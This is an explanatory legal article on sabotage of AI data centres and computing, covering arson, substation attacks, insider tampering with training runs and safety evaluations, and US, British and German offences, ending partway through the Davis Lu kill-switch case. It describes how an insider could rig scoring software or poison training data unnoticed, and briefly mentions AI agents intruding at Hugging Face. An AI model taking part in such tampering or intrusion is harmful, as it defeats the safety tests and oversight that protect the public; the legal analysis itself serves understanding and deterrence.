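# Sabotage of AI Data Centres and Computing: Legal Protection and the Design of Penalties

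## What sabotage of AI computing is and what the law has to decide

Sabotage of AI computing means deliberately destroying, interrupting or corrupting the machines used to build, test and run artificial-intelligence systems, in order to defeat the machines' purpose. These machines are usually called AI compute, a term that covers the chips, servers and networks, and the power and cooling they need to run. Some statutes use "sabotage" more narrowly, for attacks on defence property.

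Nearly all AI compute is in data centres. An arsonist can set fire to one, someone outside can cut its electricity, and an employee with the right password can change what its computers produce without causing any physical damage. Most countries already punish arson, criminal damage and computer intrusion, so a prosecutor will usually find something to charge. The harder questions are how severe the punishment should be, how to value the damage, and whether it should matter what the computers were doing at the time.

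### One building, three jobs

A data centre is a building full of servers, computers that do work for people elsewhere. Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks* reports between 4,000 and 5,000 data centres in the United States at the end of 2025, and more than 2,000 in the European Union. Many handle email, payments and web pages. AI data centres hold large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once and give off a lot of heat.

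The chips produce so much heat that the rest of the building matters as much as they do. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) lists cooling, fire suppression, door controls, water pumping stations and power distribution among the systems an adversary could target, and estimates that a medium-sized cooling system uses about 110 million gallons of water a year. Much of that water comes from municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff, so a saboteur may be able to attack the water supply without entering the data centre.

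The public sees AI computing when it serves customers: a user types a question and a trained model answers within seconds. If one data hall is down, the operator can often send the question to another.

Training comes earlier in a model's life. A model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training software feeds it examples, measures how wrong its answers are, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats this for weeks or months. No single chip could finish in a reasonable time, so developers link thousands of them into a training cluster to build one model. The chips exchange results as they work, so a fault in one part of the cluster can stall all of it. Engineers therefore save a copy of the numbers, called a checkpoint, at intervals, and after a crash they restart the run from the latest one.

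Before releasing a model, the developer will want to know what it can do and whether it is safe, including whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. Staff give it a large set of tasks, software scores the answers, and managers use the scores to decide whether to release it. Evaluation infrastructure is the computers, test sets, scoring software and records used in this process. The chips may be the least precious part, because anyone with money can rent more, whereas a secret test set or the log of a month's experiments may exist in only one place.

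The same GPUs can do all three jobs. Scheduling software assigns racks of servers to whichever team needs them, so a hall might be used to serve customers, train a model and run safety tests in the same week. Not every site works this way, and developers tend to reserve their largest clusters for training for long periods. But nobody could tell from outside the building which job was under way. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) explains that some companies fill a whole data centre while others share one, and that an attack on shared power or cooling affects every tenant, regardless of which one the attacker was targeting.

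### Destruction, interruption and silent corruption

Destruction is the simplest kind of sabotage. The attacker burns the servers, wrecks the transformers or erases the disks, and the operator has to pay for new equipment and wait for it. Other people's losses depend mostly on whether copies and spare machines existed elsewhere. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that a Russian strike in September 2026 destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one customer in 20 suffered because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Spare machines can restore a service but not information that nobody copied. Mint's *Decoded* reports that after Iranian drone strikes, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, could not restore data that customers had kept only at two Gulf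 sites, although most customers were running again elsewhere.

Interruption stops the machines working without damaging them. The operator misses the level of service it promised in its contracts, and its tenants, as Mondaq points out, then fail their own customers. Dave Wulf, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Bloomberg Government that the effects could spread to banks, pipelines and hospitals. This is a concern rather than a measured effect, and the MiroHost figure suggests that spare capacity can absorb a great deal of disruption. The same article asserts that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for the training of a model. It gives no figures, and the claim looks too strong as a general rule, since checkpoints exist to limit such losses. The claim would hold if the last checkpoint was old or the attacker took the checkpoints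 too.

The line between the two kinds of act is unclear. Tampering with the cooling may only force a shutdown, or it may overheat the GPUs and ruin them.

Silent corruption is tampering that leaves a system running but makes its output wrong without anyone noticing. An insider might alter a model's training data, or edit the scoring software so that it counts failures as passes. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with its training runs. At first, the operator sees no outage or damage. Once the tampering is discovered, engineers have to work out how far back it goes and throw away whatever they built on top of it. By then, the checkpoints (saved copies of the model from earlier in training) may also be corrupted.

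Silent corruption can be the worst of the three for outsiders. If a fire stops a safety test, the managers know they have no result and can wait, but if somebody has changed a fail to a pass, they release the model believing it is safe. Informational harm is the damage done when people lose knowledge they would have used, as happens with an interruption, or act on false information, as happens with silent corruption. The cost of repairs doesn't include either kind of damage.

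### The attacks of 2026

Most of the violence that made news in 2026 was cruder than this. On 6 April somebody fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre in his district the week before, and left a note reading "No data centers". Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’* reports that the bullets hurt no one but landed steps from the table where his eight-year-old son plays. Four days later, prosecutors allege, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he then struck the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone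 inside. Local prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The allegations were still unproven in July, when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had just set the date of the preliminary hearing. The same month, according to CNews' *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой, чтобы ускорить коррозию арматуры* (2026), the Dutch branch of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with a corrosive mixture at the foundations of an unfinished Amsterdam data centre. The developer said work continued as before.

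Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, sees the attacks as part of an old pattern. His *A Silent Escalation* (2026) describes two tracks of violence, one against people who represent technology and the other against companies and infrastructure. He places on the second track a group that burned power cables in Berlin early in the year and left thousands without electricity. He also stresses that much of the opposition to data centres is peaceful and concerns their social and environmental costs, and he warns that officials who treat it as a security threat will help the extremists to recruit. In Indianapolis, Gibson's constituents had protested for months and packed a public meeting before anyone fired a shot, and the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that the dispute has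 since moved into election campaigns. Nobody can say with confidence how common the violence is. Lubrano notes that no global database of anti-technology attacks exists, and the American Security Project notes that US operators have no general duty to report physical intrusions. The incidents in Indianapolis, San Francisco, Amsterdam and Berlin hit homes, an office door, foundations and power cables. None is reported to have stopped a model's training or a safety test.

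### The same hall on three days

Now suppose that an attacker does reach the machines. He gets into the cooling controls of one server hall and forces it to shut down. Whichever day he does this, nothing burns, the repair is the same, and the hall is out of action for the same length of time.

On the service day, customers are using the hall when it goes down. They see error messages, and some lose work or sales. The operator moves what traffic it can to other sites and owes refunds for the rest. The harm is immediate, spread in small amounts across many people, and mostly over once the hall is running again.

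On the training day, the hall is halfway through training a model, and customers notice nothing. The developer loses the computation done since the last checkpoint and the use of the machines during the repair. The new model arrives later than planned, which hurts the developer, may benefit its competitors, and deprives the public of some days' use of a product it has not yet seen.

On the test day, the hall is running the last safety test before release. Customers again notice nothing, and little computation may be lost, because a test can be a far smaller job than a training run. But the developer doesn't get the test result. If it waits and runs the test again, the attack has caused only a short delay. If the managers release the model anyway, perhaps because the test records are gone too or a launch date is close, people who never dealt with the company bear a risk that the test might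 have revealed. The size of the harm therefore depends on a decision that someone else makes after the attack, and it is not obvious how far the law should hold the attacker responsible for that decision.

### Five questions for legislators and judges

If the police catch him, a court has to decide which offence applies, what he must have known, how to grade the offence, how to count the loss, and who can be penalised. A legislature that wants to give AI compute special protection has to answer the same questions in advance.

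The choice of offence depends on the attacker's method as much as on the result. If he had started a fire, the charge would be arson. Because he broke into the control system, it is more likely to be a computer crime. If he had bombed a substation, as in the Mesa substation bombing, laws on energy facilities might apply, even though the hall would shut down in all three cases. The Amsterdam balloon case raises a different difficulty because the activists attacked a data centre that did not yet contain any computers.

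The law also has to define the mental element, which is what the prosecution must prove the accused knew or intended. Proving that he meant to shut the hall down may be easy, but the law must decide whether the prosecution also has to prove that he knew a safety test was running. If so, a heavier penalty for sabotage during a test will apply to insiders, who can read the schedule, and to hardly anyone else. If not, two outsiders with the same plan and intentions could receive different sentences because only one of them happened to strike during a test, even though neither had seen the schedule.

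Grading means dividing an offence into levels with different maximum or minimum penalties. Legislators can grade by the method, the injuries, the money lost or the kind of target. In the case against Moreno-Gama, the U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of five to 20 years for the explosives charge and a maximum of ten years for the unregistered firearm charge. Those figures depend on the means of attack, so they would be the same if the targeted business had been a bank. Grading by function would make the penalty depend on what the target was being used for, so each of the three days could carry its own maximum. An aggravating factor is a milder device that raises the sentence within an offence without creating a new offence.

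Loss is the sum that a statute or sentencing rule attributes to the offence, and restitution is the money that a court orders the offender to pay the victim. Both are fairly easy to apply to ordinary property. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Salem Man Pleads Guilty in Firebombing Attack on Tesla Dealership* (2026) reports damage to a showroom and seven cars, puts Tesla's losses at more than $500,000, and records the defendant's agreement to repay them in full. The refunds of the service day and the machine time of the training day can also be roughly priced. A missing test result has no market price, and the people who might be harmed by its absence do not own the hall and may never learn that they were victims.

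The last question is whether the law can reach and deter the offender. The Salem defendant was within easy reach, since he lived less than a mile from the dealership and left fingerprints on his Molotov cocktails. A foreign drone crew would be much harder to reach, and where AI agents do the intruding, as at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, a court would first have to find a person who had committed a crime. The threat of punishment may not have deterred even a suspect who is now in custody. Lubrano quotes a passage from the manifesto attributed to Moreno-Gama about having to set an example for others who would kill. If he did write it, a higher maximum sentence would probably not have deterred him from making the trip from Texas.

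## Criminal law on physical attacks and cut power supplies

In the United States, arson and vandalism are mostly matters for the states. A federal prosecutor needs a link to something Congress has power to regulate or protect, such as trade between states, government property or national defence. None of the main federal offences of destroying property mentions data centres or AI, so the prosecutor has to find one that fits the method of attack and the kind of property damaged.

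### Fire and explosives

Section 844(i) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code is usually the best fit for a private AI data centre. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant maliciously used fire or an explosive to damage or destroy property, or tried to, and that the property was in use in interstate or foreign commerce or in an activity affecting that commerce. This description of the offence matches a copy of the U.S. Code checked on 31 August 2026. Courts generally take "maliciously" to cover either wanting the damage or ignoring an obvious risk of it.

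The penalty is five to 20 years in prison. If the attack injures anyone, including a firefighter, the range is seven to 40 years. If anyone dies, the court can impose life imprisonment or death. An attempt carries the same range as a completed attack.

A data centre that sells computing to customers in other states easily meets the commerce test. The Supreme Court limited the test in *Jones v. United States* (2000), holding that a family home fell outside the section even though its mortgage, insurance and gas came from other states. The owner has to be actively using the building for commerce. A training cluster with no customers yet probably still qualifies, because developing a product for sale is a commercial activity. A half-built data centre is a harder case, since the defence could argue that it is not yet in use.

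If the US government owns or leases the property, or the owner receives federal financial assistance, section 844(f) applies. The basic range is also five to 20 years, but the maximum rises to 40 if the attacker creates a substantial risk of injury, whereas section 844(i) requires an actual injury. A night-time fire that endangers a guard without injuring them could therefore carry a maximum of 40 years in a hall leased to a federal agency, but 20 in a private hall.

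Section 844(i) covers only damage by fire or explosives. A man who smashes equipment in a private server hall with a sledgehammer has not committed this offence, even if he destroys far more than a petrol bomb would have done. He will probably face only state charges, unless the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer crime, covers what he did, or the machines have some connection with the government or defence.

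### Electricity, communications and defence

Attacks on the power supply are a separate offence under section 1366 of the U.S. Code, *Destruction of an energy facility*, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" damages the property of a facility involved in producing, storing, transmitting or distributing energy. The maximum sentence is 20 years if the damage exceeds $100,000, or if any amount of damage causes a significant interruption or impairment of the facility's work. Damage above $5,000 that meets neither condition carries up to five years. For attempts, the court uses the damage that the attacker would have done if he had succeeded. Section 1366 has no minimum sentence.

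Federal prosecutors rarely charge the offence of destroying an energy facility. An archived Justice Department manual page, *Destruction Of Government Property*, quotes a Senate report in which Congress expected its use to be "selective". The page still gives a ten-year maximum sentence, which Congress doubled in 2001. TRAC's federal enforcement statistics page, *Destruction of an energy facility*, lists three prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 through May.

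A server hall consumes electricity and doesn't distribute it to anyone, so it is hard to classify as an energy facility. But some large AI sites have their own gas turbines, batteries and substations, and a prosecutor could reasonably argue that those parts qualify. The definition also includes energy facilities under construction, so an unfinished substation has clearer federal protection than the unfinished server hall it is meant to supply.

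Section 1362 of the U.S. Code protects communications lines, stations and systems, but only if the United States operates or controls them or they serve military or civil defence functions. Most private AI data centres fall outside it, though equipment that carries military communications could be covered. Deliberately obstructing or delaying a transmission is an offence even if nothing is broken, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Section 1361, on government property, might apply in the sledgehammer case if the servers belong to a federal agency or a manufacturer is building them for one. Damage above $1,000 then carries up to ten years.

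The last of the main offences is in the criminal code's chapter on "Sabotage". Section 2155 of the U.S. Code, *Destruction of national-defense materials, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities*, carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. The definitions, as reprinted by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, cover property ranging from ammunition to livestock and standing timber, as well as any other article suitable for use in national defence. Advanced AI chips would fit that description fairly easily.

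The difficulty for prosecutors is proving that the defendant intended to injure, interfere with or obstruct the national defence of the United States. Someone who burns a training cluster because he thinks AI will put people out of work doesn't have that intention, even if the army rents part of the building. Section 2153 of the U.S. Code, which applies in wartime or a declared national emergency, requires only that the attacker had reason to believe his act might obstruct the war or defence activities. The maximum sentence is 30 years. Presidents have kept some emergencies in force for decades to run sanctions programmes, but a court probably wouldn't accept one of those as sufficient.

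The table shows how these rules apply to attacks on an ordinary private AI data centre and its electricity supply, assuming that nobody is hurt and that the site does no government or defence work.

| Attack | Federal offence | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol bomb damages the server hall | 844(i) | 5 to 20 years |
| Sledgehammer destroys the servers | None of those above | State law applies |
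| Intruder does $2,000 of damage to a substation and causes a significant interruption | 1366(a) | Up to 20 years |
| Intruder does $2,000 of damage to a substation, with no significant interruption caused or attempted | None of those above | State law applies |
| Bomb does $150,000 of damage to a substation | 844(i) or 1366(a) | 5 to 20 years, or up to 20 years |

A prosecutor who charges the bomber under section 1366 can add a charge under section 844(h), which carries a further ten years for anyone who uses fire or an explosive to commit another federal felony. The judge must order those years to be served after the other sentence.

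### When terrorism raises the sentence

The United States has no general federal crime of domestic terrorism, but it does define a "federal crime of terrorism", which mainly matters when a judge sentences someone for another offence. Under section 2332b(g)(5) of the U.S. Code, that offence must be on a long list, and the offender must have meant it to sway the government through "intimidation or coercion" or to punish the government for something it had done. The list includes sections 844(i), 1361, 1362 and 2155, and the 20-year version of section 1366 but not the five-year version.

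If both conditions are met, guideline 3A1.4 applies. US judges calculate a recommended sentencing range from a grid, based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The guideline, set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Terrorism* (2012), adds 12 levels to the offence, raises the result to level 32 if it is still lower, and puts the defendant in criminal history category VI, the most serious, even if he has no criminal record.

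A finding about the offender's purpose can roughly quadruple the recommended sentence. For an arsonist with no record whose offence comes out at level 24, the recommended range is 51 to 63 months, and the five-year minimum in section 844(i) raises the bottom of that range to 60. The terrorism adjustment moves him to level 36 and category VI, where the range is 324 to 405 months. That exceeds the statutory maximum of 20 years, so the maximum becomes the recommended sentence. The judge must do this calculation but has been free since 2005 to impose a different sentence.

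The finding concerns the attacker's attitude to the government, so an attacker who wants to frighten a company into stopping a training run doesn't meet the test on that ground alone. He may meet it if he also wants to frighten Congress into banning such runs. I suspect few attackers would have one aim without the other, since people who want a company to stop building AI often want the government to force it to stop.

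Jessica Reznicek pleaded guilty to conspiring to damage the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which a private company was building. The trial judge applied the terrorism adjustment despite the private ownership and sentenced her to eight years in prison. The court of appeals upheld the sentence in 2022 without deciding whether the adjustment was correct, because the judge had said she would have imposed the same sentence anyway. The appeal therefore did not settle whether the adjustment can apply to attacks on data centres, where the immediate victim will usually be a company too. Benlloch (2026), in *New Canaries, Old Coal Mines*, cites the case as an example of the adjustment's "creeping expansion". The law-journal comment *Sentencing Terror in All Forms* (2026) also describes the rule's spread from international terrorism to domestic cases.

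### Seth Pendley and the Amazon data centre

The clearest American precedent is the case of Seth Pendley, a Texan in his twenties who told an FBI source over an encrypted messaging app in January 2021 that he planned to blow up a data centre. According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, he later showed the source a hand-drawn map of a site on Smith Switch Road in Virginia, with his routes in and out. The source introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. On 8 April Pendley collected inert devices that he believed were bombs and learned how to detonate them. Agents arrested him after he loaded them into his car.

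Pendley pleaded guilty to a malicious attempt to destroy a building with an explosive, which normally carries five to 20 years in prison. On 1 October 2021 Judge Reed O'Connor sentenced him to ten years, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. Pendley had hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". Nothing suggests that destroying one building could have done that, but the prosecution didn't need to show that it could.

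His motives seem to fit the terrorism definition. He believed that the servers worked for the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, and he wanted to provoke "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would turn Americans against what he saw as a dictatorship. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention the adjustment. Even with the usual three-level reduction for a guilty plea, the adjustment would have left him at level 29 or higher in category VI, where the range starts at 151 months, but he received 120. So either the judge didn't apply the adjustment, or he applied it and then sentenced below the recommended range.

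### Xander McLendon and the Mesa substation

The Arizona case has not reached trial. The authorities allege that in the early hours of 21 June 2026, Xander McLendon, 23, broke into a fenced substation in Mesa belonging to the utility Salt River Project. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* reports that the substation serves data centres at the Elliot Tech Center. McLendon was allegedly trying to fix a home-made bomb to a circuit breaker when it exploded and started a fire. The authorities say he called the emergency services himself, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* reports that he went to hospital with severe burns.

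A state grand jury indicted him in October on five felony charges (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). First-degree burglary is a class 3 felony, while arson, criminal damage and two counts of weapons misconduct are class 4, which is less serious under Arizona law. The burglary, the arson and one of the weapons counts are also labelled "dangerous", which exposes him to longer prison terms.

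Rossmann puts the damage at nearly $148,000. McLendon is in custody on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to start on 10 March 2027.

The most serious charge is the burglary. Arizona treats burglary as first-degree when the burglar carries explosives or a deadly weapon. As a class 3 dangerous felony, it carries five to 15 years for a first offender, while the arson charge carries four to eight. The severity of the charges therefore depends much more on the bomb and the break-in than on the data centres.

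A federal prosecutor could instead have charged the same facts under section 1366. The $148,000 in damage exceeds that section's $100,000 threshold, so the 20-year maximum would be available without proof of a power cut. That matters because FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* reports that the utility had no outages. Federal prosecutors have brought such cases before. The Justice Department's *Engineer Indicted for Bombing Energy Facilities in California* describes how prosecutors charged Peter Karasev, over two transformers in San Jose, with both destroying energy facilities and using fire or explosives to commit a federal crime. The Justice Department has also charged Zachary Rosenthal over attacks on six substations in Washington State. For comparison, the Justice Department reports that in a recent federal arson case in Mesa,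 a man named Moses received five years, the statutory minimum for a single count, for setting fire to a Tesla dealership.

The published facts are not enough to determine whether a terrorism adjustment could apply if the McLendon case were federal. Police said in June that they didn't know the motive. The fact that a substation supplies data centres doesn't prove that the attacker was trying to stop them, let alone to influence the government.

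### What changes when the target is the power supply

Section 844(i) covers the bombing of both server halls and substations, because an electricity company's equipment is also in commercial use. For an attack on a substation, the prosecutor can instead charge section 1366, which also allows the extra ten years under section 844(h).

Under federal law, someone who cuts cables at a substation and causes a significant interruption faces up to 20 years in prison, regardless of the cable's value, while cutting cables inside a private server hall may not be a federal property offence at all.

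Another difference is that the $100,000 threshold refers to damage to the energy facility's property. If an intruder does $4,000 of damage at a substation and the data centre loses $3 million worth of computing, the $3 million doesn't count towards the threshold. The data centre's loss may be evidence that the interruption was significant, but the prosecutor has to prove that the substation's own work was impaired. The substation may therefore have suffered a significant interruption even if batteries and generators at the data centre keep the computers running. The prosecutor has a weaker case if the substation keeps working but a voltage dip crashes a training run, even though the AI developer has lost more.

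A sensible reason for protecting electricity in this way is that a substation may also supply homes, hospitals and water pumps, and an attacker usually can't choose which of them to cut off. That reason is unrelated to AI, and it is weaker for a substation that supplies a single industrial customer.

### Britain and Germany

English law already covers physical attacks on data centres. The Criminal Damage Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to destroy or damage another person's property intentionally or recklessly without lawful excuse. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. It rises to life if the attacker uses fire, which makes the offence arson, or if he intends to endanger someone's life or is reckless about doing so. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove a link with commerce, energy or defence, so the same offence covers a server rack and a substation.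 Under the sentencing guidelines, the judge can treat serious economic or social consequences as a sign of greater harm, so the prosecution could raise the loss of a training run.

British judges must also treat a terrorist connection as an aggravating factor. The Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism to include serious damage to property and action designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system, if the aim is to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political or ideological cause. The judge decides how much to add to the sentence, whereas the American guidelines set an increase of 12 levels.

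Section 12 of the National Security Act 2023 creates an offence of sabotage, and section 18 covers preparing for it. Both carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. For sabotage, the prosecution must prove that the defendant damaged an asset intentionally or recklessly, for a purpose that he knew or ought to have known was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. "Damage" includes a loss of function, availability or reliability, including a temporary one, so cutting off a data centre's electricity could qualify even if no equipment was harmed. The defendant must also have been acting for a foreign power or intending to benefit one. The sabotage offence therefore does not cover an activist who attacks a data centre on his own account, however much damage he does.

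Germany comes closest to a general offence of attacking infrastructure. Section 316b of its Criminal Code punishes anyone who prevents or disrupts the operation of certain services by destroying, damaging, removing or altering the equipment they use, or by cutting off their electricity. These services include public transport, the public supply of water, light, heat and power, and businesses that are vital to supplying the population. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In especially serious cases, typically those in which the attack impairs the supply of vital goods to the population, the range is six months to ten years. These penalties were in force at the beginning of 2026, and any later increase would apply only to offences committed after it took effect.

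Section 316b plainly covers a substation that feeds the public grid, and the burning of power cables in Berlin looks like a clear case. It is much more doubtful that the section covers a private AI data centre. A court might accept that a hall running hospital or payment systems belongs to a vital business, but it would be hard to say that of a cluster training a chatbot. Ordinary criminal law still protects the developer. German arson law covers business premises and machinery and carries one to ten years in prison. Simple property damage without fire carries at most two years, and a separate offence of computer sabotage covers more serious interference with data processing.

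### What the computers were doing

An arsonist who burns the server hall faces five to 20 years under section 844(i), whether he does it on the service day, the training day or the test day described earlier. The prosecutor has to prove that the building was in commercial use, and serving customers, training a product and testing it before sale all meet that requirement. The choice of day makes no difference under the English law of arson either.

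Some of the other offences do depend on what a facility is for. Sections 1362 and 2155 distinguish defence from civilian uses, and section 316b distinguishes services the public depends on from everything else. A safety test on a commercial model would normally fall into the less protected category under both distinctions, even if its result would determine whether millions of people used the model.

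An American judge can still consider the lost test when choosing a sentence between five and 20 years. Section 844(i) does not specify how much weight to give it, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the arsonist knew a test was running.

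## Criminal law on tampering with training runs and test systems

Corrupting a training run from a keyboard does no physical damage, so the offences of arson and destroying energy facilities are of little use against it. American prosecutors instead use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986 and now section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Most of the Act concerns unauthorised access to computers, but paragraph (a)(5) covers damage, including most ways of spoiling a model or a safety test while leaving the hardware intact.

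### The three damage offences

The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* divides paragraph (a)(5) into three offences. Offence (A) applies to someone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Offence (B) applies to someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly damages it. Offence (C) requires the same unauthorised access, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove any state of mind about the damage, only that the intruder caused both damage and a loss.

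The maximum prison terms for a first offence depend on whether the attack caused one of six harms that the Act lists.

| Offence | Must the access be unauthorised? | State of mind about the damage | Maximum without a listed harm | Maximum with a listed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | No | Intent | 1 year | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Yes | Recklessness | 1 year | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Yes | None required | 1 year | 1 year |

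A computer needs no special status to be a "protected computer" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* describes the Act as protecting federal computers, bank computers and computers connected to the internet. Some developers keep their test machines offline to contain dangerous models, but these machines are probably protected too, because the definition also covers any computer used in a way that affects interstate or foreign commerce. Using a machine to test a product before sale should meet that requirement, as it should for arson.

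Offence (A) requires a transmission, so it doesn't cover someone who smashes servers with a sledgehammer. It can apply to an intruder who shuts down a server hall through its cooling controls, because the intruder sends a command that makes the computers unavailable. How the command or program reaches the computer hardly matters. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), a federal appeals court treated loading an erasure program onto a laptop as a transmission, whether the program came over the internet or from a disk.

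Poisoned training data is a harder case. Someone might post doctored pictures on his own website, hoping that AI developers will copy them. Some artists already do roughly this with a program called Nightshade, to discourage companies from training image generators on their work. A prosecutor could argue that the artist caused the transmission, but the developer fetched the pictures itself, and no court appears to have decided the point.

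Offence (A) requires intent to cause the damage, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the offender knew what the computer was for. Someone who deliberately wipes a disk is guilty whether they thought it held hotel bookings or the results of a safety test.

VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1030* lists the harms that turn offences (A) and (B) from misdemeanours into felonies: losses of at least $5,000 within a year; actual or potential interference with someone's medical care; physical injury; a threat to public health or safety; damage to a government computer used for justice, defence or national security; and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year.

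An attack on a training run will nearly always meet one of these conditions. A single harmful command can damage ten servers in a training cluster. The $5,000 threshold is also easy to reach, because "loss" includes the reasonable cost of investigating the attack and restoring the system.

Altering one line in a score file is less clearly a felony. The prosecutor could add up the hours that engineers spent investigating it. He could also argue that the false score threatened public safety, but he would then need evidence that the model was dangerous and that the company was going to rely on the score. The maximum sentence under (A) rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if he knowingly or recklessly causes death. To seek those maximums after a falsified safety test, a prosecutor would have to trace the injury or death back through the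 managers' decision to release the model.

### Damage that leaves everything running

The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program ...". This covers a server crash, which impairs availability, and also silent corruption, which impairs integrity even if nothing stops working.

The numbers that make up a trained model are data. Someone who changes some of them so that the model gives wrong answers about one subject impairs their integrity, even though the model loads and runs as before. Swapping the labels on training examples likewise impairs the integrity of the training data. An employee who rigs the scoring software impairs a program, and every false score it then produces is impaired information.

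The courts have already dealt with a similar case. In *United States v. Michael Thomas*, Costa (2017), a federal appeals judge, upheld the conviction of an IT manager who, among other things, had entered false contact details into his employer's alert system. The system still ran, but its warnings no longer reached the staff. Costa treated this as one of the damaging acts.

Some ways of ruining a safety test fall outside the definition of damage. A secret test set loses much of its value if someone copies it and publishes the questions, because developers can then train their models on the answers. But the original file is still complete and available, and most courts do not regard copying alone as damage. The copier may have committed an access offence or stolen a trade secret. An evaluator who deliberately chooses easy questions is even harder to charge under paragraph (a)(5), because he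 has not altered any data and the software records real answers and scores them correctly. His employer could dismiss him, and he might face a fraud charge if he deceived someone for gain.

### Permission to use and permission to harm

The people who work on a model are best placed to corrupt it unnoticed. They have passwords, they know which files matter, and their logins raise no suspicion.

The access offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are a poor fit for insiders who tamper with systems they are allowed to use. In the Sixth Circuit's *Royal Truck & Trailer Sales and Service, Inc. v. Kraft* (2020), an employer sued two employees under the Act after they left to join a competitor. As the law firm FBT Gibbons summarises the ruling, the Act penalises people who breach a computer's barriers, not people who misuse legitimate access. Other appeals courts disagreed at the time. The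 Supreme Court settled the matter in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling for a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database whatever his reason. By the same reasoning, an engineer with access to the training code doesn't commit an access offence by opening it with bad intentions.

Thomas tried to extend this protection to the damage offences. He worked for ClickMotive, a company that hosted websites, and was upset that it had fired a friend in his department. Over one weekend he deleted 625 backup files, diverted executives' emails to himself and changed a setting so that staff would lose remote access the next time someone rebooted the system. He left a resignation letter in the office. At trial and on appeal, he argued that he was authorised to do damage because his job had included deleting files and taking systems offline.

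Costa disagreed because the wording of offence (A) applies "without authorization" to the damage, whereas the access offences apply it to the access. The question was therefore whether Thomas had permission for each act of damage. ClickMotive had no specific rule about deleting backups, but Costa concluded that no reasonable employee could have thought such acts were allowed.

The ruling matters for AI developers because their engineers stop jobs, overwrite weights and delete old checkpoints every week. Thomas's reading would have exempted all of them from the damage offence. Costa's reading lets the jury distinguish an engineer who deletes old checkpoints to free space from one who deletes the only good checkpoint out of spite. The harder case is an engineer who had a plausible technical reason for a change that turned out badly. Costa suggested looking at the "expected norms of intended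 use", which will be easier to establish for email and backups than for an experimental training run with few settled norms.

An insider also has to intend the damage. Costa cites a 1996 Senate report in which Congress limited insiders' criminal liability in this way. Suppose an engineer knows that his team has banned untested code from the main cluster, runs some anyway, and doesn't care whether it spoils the training run. He is probably not liable under paragraph (a)(5). Offence (A) doesn't apply because he didn't intend the damage, and (B) and (C) don't apply because he was allowed onto the cluster. An outsider who broke in and was then equally careless could get five years in prison.

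### Davis Lu's kill switch

The clearest recent example of an insider sentenced for sabotage is Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing a local news site, identifies the company as Eaton, a power-management firm. Lu began to sabotage its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities. By August 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, he had planted code that ran in endless loops until servers crashed or froze, and written code to delete colleagues' profiles.

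Lu had also written a kill switch, a program that would lock out every user if his account was disabled in Active Directory, the system that holds the company's user accounts. He called it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". When the company dismissed him on 9 September 2019 and disabled his account, the program locked out thousands of users around the world.

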